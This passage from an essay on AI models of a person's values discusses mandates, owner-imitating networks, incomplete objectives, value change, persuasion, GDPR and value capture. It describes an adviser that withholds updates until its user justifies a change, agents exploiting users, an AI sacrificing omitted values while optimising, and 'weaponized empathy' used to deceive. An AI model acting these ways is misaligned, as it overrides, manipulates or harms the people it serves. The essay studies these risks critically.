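A written mandate would help. If Ana's says "accept any shared lift that adds less than ten minutes to my journey", she, an auditor or a court could compare it with the lifts her agent accepted. Krier relies more on competition and expects users to abandon agents that exploit them. That works only if users notice the exploitation, and a small loss on each of a million automatic deals would be hard to notice with nothing to compare the deals against. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) goes beyond competition between existing providers and recommends public access to computing power and independent AI models, common technical standards, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out rivals.

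The obvious objection is that showing the other side one's mandate weakens one's bargaining position. Suppose Ana would let a lorry through for as little as €40, and a detour would cost the lorry's owner €90. Any price in between benefits both of them. If the lorry's agent can read her limit, it will offer €41. Krier wants users to have complete privacy and control over their profiles, but also wants offers to be public and auditable in cases such as a billionaire trying to close a beach for a party. To protect users, Krier suggests techniques including zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Ana's agent might use one to prove that a deal falls within her mandate without revealing the €40.

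So bargaining gives Ana a reason to want a model that she and an auditor can read but that is hidden from everyone else. Krier does not ask for the whole model to be readable, even to Ana. The agent would learn about her through conversations, sliders and continuous learning. Krier says the hardest part is designing an agent that is aligned with its user and showing that it is.

### An AI trained to imitate its owner

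Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, proposes in *Guardian Angels* (2026) putting a person's values into the neural network itself. Branwen complains that chatbots' memory features store simple facts, such as where a user lives, and that an hour spent correcting a chatbot is mostly wasted because the underlying model never changes.

Branwen's alternative starts with a language model trained on everything its owner has written, such as emails and chat logs. The model then keeps training on each new message and answer, a technique called dynamic evaluation. Several versions of the model run side by side, and when their predictions differ, the system sends its owner a question. It trains on the answer, so in theory no question should need repeating. Over time the questions should fall to a few hard ones a day. Branwen estimates that the continual training would make the system at least three times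 as expensive as ordinary use, and suggests designing for a cost of over $1,000 a month.

This design has advantages over a text file. Ana's corrections change the network directly, whereas a chatbot may ignore a line in its instructions. The system could also learn things she would never think to write down. Branwen speculates that it would be harder to hijack, because a model trained to act like Ana should be no more likely than she is to follow instructions hidden in a stranger's email.

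But Ana can't see what the system has learned. Suppose she softens a harsh draft to a student. The system might infer that she is gentle with students, with this student, or with anyone who writes late at night, and she will find out which only from later drafts. Branwen accepts that only the owner can judge the results, and says the test is whether the owner thinks "that is what I would have said—but better". The choice-blindness experiments, in which people defended answers they had never given, cast doubt on that test. The test also needs a standard for "better". Ana's emails show her impatience as well as her kindness, and a system that learns to predict them will learn both unless she tells it which to drop.

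The proposal does include a readable summary of the system's owner. Branwen suggests that the system write this summary in a file called PRINCIPAL.md, use it to annotate the training data, and measure how useful a question was by how much the answer changed the file. Ana could edit the file before the next round of training, but the network might not learn what she wrote. In summer 2026, Branwen was still exploring a first prototype, to be trained on personal writings that include over a million chat messages.

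### What happens to a value the model leaves out

Any list of Ana's values will be incomplete. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human values are so complex that leaving out a single one could ruin the result. In his example, a powerful AI that had every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition, might find the best possible experience and replay it forever.

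Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn a version of this worry into a theorem. Their model makes these assumptions:

- A person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them.
- The AI's objective includes only some of the attributes and never changes.
- The AI keeps going until it has raised its objective as far as possible.
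- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or as bad as you like. This holds, for example, if each attribute matters less and less, relative to its cost, as the person gets more of it, along with some technical conditions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any level of well-being, however low, the AI will eventually bring the person down to that level or below it if a missing attribute can fall far enough. This is true for every choice of included attributes and every method of optimisation. The AI can always gain a little more of what its objective includes by giving up some of what it leaves out, and nothing makes it stop. They also prove that the assumption about how far a missing attribute can fall is necessary, because without it some incomplete objectives avoid this outcome.

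Their example is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is their sum, and the limit on resources is

$$s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2 + s_4^2 \le 100$$

The designers tell the AI to maximise only the first two, which are easier to measure. With starting values chosen for illustration, the feed could develop like this:

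| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |

The AI helps at first and then does harm, so early success does not prove that the objective is safe. The loss here is small because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would not free any more resources, but in the general theorem, the attribute missing from the objective can keep falling.

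Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to forbid the AI to change anything its objective doesn't mention, which is difficult because nobody has a full list of those things. The other is for the person to update the objective regularly. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the AI wastes no resources, the world changes slowly under the AI's actions compared with how often the person updates the objective, and each new objective includes the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. If the AI can waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Under suitable conditions, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

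This theorem covers any fixed objective that leaves something out, so a hidden model is no safer under it. A readable model may leave out more, as the named film dimensions of Wojtowicz and colleagues did. But the second remedy depends on someone noticing which value is missing, which is easier when the model's values are listed. Suppose a system runs Ana's hospital for a long time based only on years of life gained and dependents. Patients without dependents who would gain little might wait indefinitely. Anyone who reads the model can see that it omits waiting time. The danger is much smaller when the system only chooses between two patients for one kidney, because it has little scope to sacrifice anything else.

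### When the owner changes

A model can also hold people to values they have outgrown, which Lang calls the anchoring problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" and keep to the values its user started with, but then it ignores real changes of mind. It can instead "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever the user says today, which means accepting every excuse.

Suppose the lapsed vegetarian tells the adviser that its description of them is wrong. Lang sees three possible explanations: the model was wrong from the start, the user has changed, or the user still holds the value but disowns it because it is hard to live up to. "I never believed that" suggests the first and "I no longer believe that" the second, but a user in the third case could say either.

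Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the user and the adviser must each give reasons. A sudden, major change that the user can hardly explain needs more justification than a small one. The adviser cannot overrule the user, but it can refuse to update its model until the user gives a good enough reason.

This seems acceptable for an adviser whose advice Ana can ignore, but not for an agent that spends her money, because she would have to persuade the agent before it followed her instructions. People can change their wills without persuading their lawyers. An agent could instead apply her change immediately, tell her that it conflicts with what she said before, and wait for confirmation if the next step is irreversible. Co-reasoning also gives the adviser a chance to talk Ana out of a sincere change, and participants in the chat-profile study did give in to an AI's explanations.

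Anchoring is no worse with written models. A network trained on ten years of Ana's emails may hold her to her past values more firmly than a page she can rewrite in a minute. Continual training can cause the opposite problem by treating a bad month as a change of character. With a written model, Ana can at least date each version and compare them. Lang also wants the adviser to explain truthfully why it doubts what its user says, which is easier if it can point to a line the user wrote two years ago.

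### Persuasion and profiling

Someone who knows what Ana cares about can use it to influence her. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of a person to deceive or misdirect them. This can happen without a written profile, because their own system inferred people's values from casual chats. But a written profile makes it easier for a thief or an advertiser, who can copy the profile and use it immediately.

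How much such knowledge helps a persuader is uncertain. In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), Sandra Matz and others had ChatGPT tailor messages to people's personality, political ideology or moral concerns. Across studies with 1,788 participants, these messages were more influential than messages that were not tailored to the reader. Francesco Salvi and others (2025) ran an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4 debated participants, sometimes with facts about them such as their age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it had no clear advantage over people.

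Larger studies of political messages found that personalisation had less effect. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) tested GPT-4's messages on 8,587 people and found that tailoring them to the reader made no significant difference. Hackenburg and others (2025) tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while personalisation mattered much less. Most of these studies personalised messages using basic facts or a few traits, and all of them tested short exchanges, so they don't show how persuasive an assistant could be with a detailed value profile and a year of daily conversations. Today's models are also more capable than the ones tested.

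Even an honest explanation of a value model can be used to manipulate people. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, defends an "indifference view", on which influence is manipulative when the influencer doesn't care whether it gives the other person good reasons. Suppose an assistant tells Ana that it chose an insurance policy because she values her family. This may be accurate, but if the company displays the explanation only because it increases sales, it is manipulative on Klenk's view. If the company kept the model hidden, it would have no such explanation to display, though it could still make one up. *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) raises a related concern about the "disciplinary power" of showing people how algorithms work.

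### What EU data law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to value profiles whether or not they are written out for the user to read. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court held that personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person. The regulation gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, and companies generally need explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use them. In 2022 the court ruled that this protection also covers data that reveal sensitive information only indirectly. A profile that lets a reader infer Ana's religion would probably qualify for the special protection, but a high score for caring might not.

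Ana has the right to obtain a copy of her data and to have inaccurate data corrected. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the right of correction covers profiles as well as the data behind them, but it has limits. In the guidelines' example, a medical system places someone in a group at high risk of heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if the person never becomes ill, because it only states a probability, but the person can add a statement to it. If a company's profile gives an 80% chance that Ana puts families first, she may similarly find it hard to prove the figure wrong. A record of what she chose last year is accurate even if she regrets the choice.

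The law therefore does more to let Ana see her data than to make the system follow her corrections. She can stop a company from profiling her for direct marketing by objecting. She can also transfer data she provided from one company to another, but the authorities' guidelines exclude what the first company inferred from those data. She can therefore transfer a value statement she wrote herself, but has no equivalent right to transfer a profile that software built from her chats. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, so some details may have changed.

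A readable model makes these rights easier to use. If a belief about Ana exists only as a pattern across billions of numbers in a network, it is hard to say what copying or correcting it would mean.

### When a number replaces the value

Some objections apply mainly to models that people can read. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes two friends who skipped the opera on holiday because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily Fitbit targets. They had probably never decided that walking mattered more than art or friendship. Nguyen calls this value capture, which happens when someone with rich or still-forming values encounters a simple version of them from outside, often a number, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own life.

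Nguyen's main example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News & World Report*. According to research by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, choosing a school used to make students think about what they wanted from a legal career, because different schools had different missions. After the rankings appeared, most students seemed to want only the highest-ranked school that would take them.

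People can be captured without changing how they describe their values. An academic may still claim to care about truth but judge every article by its citations. The same could happen to Ana. She began with a sense of what a family loses when a parent dies, and the analyst turned it into five years. After a year of using the model, she might still say that families matter but look only at whether the dependents box is ticked.

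One reply is that, under Nguyen's own definition, using a simple measure isn't value capture if the person chose it, monitors it and revises it in light of their fuller values. Ana supplied the five-year figure herself and can change it. Ready-made models, such as a profile based on a fixed list of values or a constitution copied from an online marketplace, are riskier. Nguyen argues that people flourish when they adjust their values to their own experience, as Nguyen did by switching from pursuing harder climbing routes to looking for elegant ones.

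The reply is not fully reassuring, because Nguyen has heard many people say that they bought a Fitbit for their health and realized years later that they had forgotten that goal. Warnings may not help much either. The United Nations published its Human Development Index with a long report on how crude the ranking was, but governments still competed to rise in it, even though a higher rank brought them no concrete reward. A better protection might be to have Ana judge some new cases before she sees the model's answer, and then ask her which details she noticed about the patients are missing from the model. The evidence for value capture comes mostly from institutional rankings and metrics, so it is still unclear whether a model of a person's own values would have the same effect.

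### Having to justify oneself to outsiders

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in 2002 that people who know that everything they write will become public tend to hide their real reasons and invent more acceptable ones. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks transparency does further harm, because people may also stop acting on reasons that outsiders wouldn't understand. Experts then use less of their expertise, and members of a community may set aside what they know from shared experience, such as living under a particular kind of oppression.

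One of Nguyen's examples is Charity Navigator, which for years rated charities largely by how little they spent on running costs. Donors could easily understand this measure, and it seemed a sensible way to detect waste. But charities competing for good ratings cut staff and budgets so far that they became worse at their work.

A kidney committee could have the same problem. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient won't cope with the treatment after a transplant but be unable to justify that judgment to a newspaper. If the hospital publishes each member's value model, the doctor may rely on age and test results instead, and Ana may drop a consideration that comes from having cared for her mother.

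How strong this objection is depends on who reads the model. Nguyen's argument concerns experts who have to satisfy the general public, and Nguyen expects less harm when other experts do the checking. Ana is not an outsider to her own values, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to a profile that only she and her assistant use. A milder version still applies, because she may leave out whatever she can't put into words. This resembles the particularist's complaint that no list of principles is ever complete, and it is one reason to let her override the model without explaining why.

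Nguyen doesn't reject transparency, because it also exposes bias and corruption. It is most justified when the people being checked are likely to be biased or corrupt and the people checking them are careful and well-intentioned. A biased committee member could cause a patient's death, so by that standard Ana's hospital has a good case for reading the rules she uses to allocate kidneys, but not the profile her assistant uses to answer her mail.
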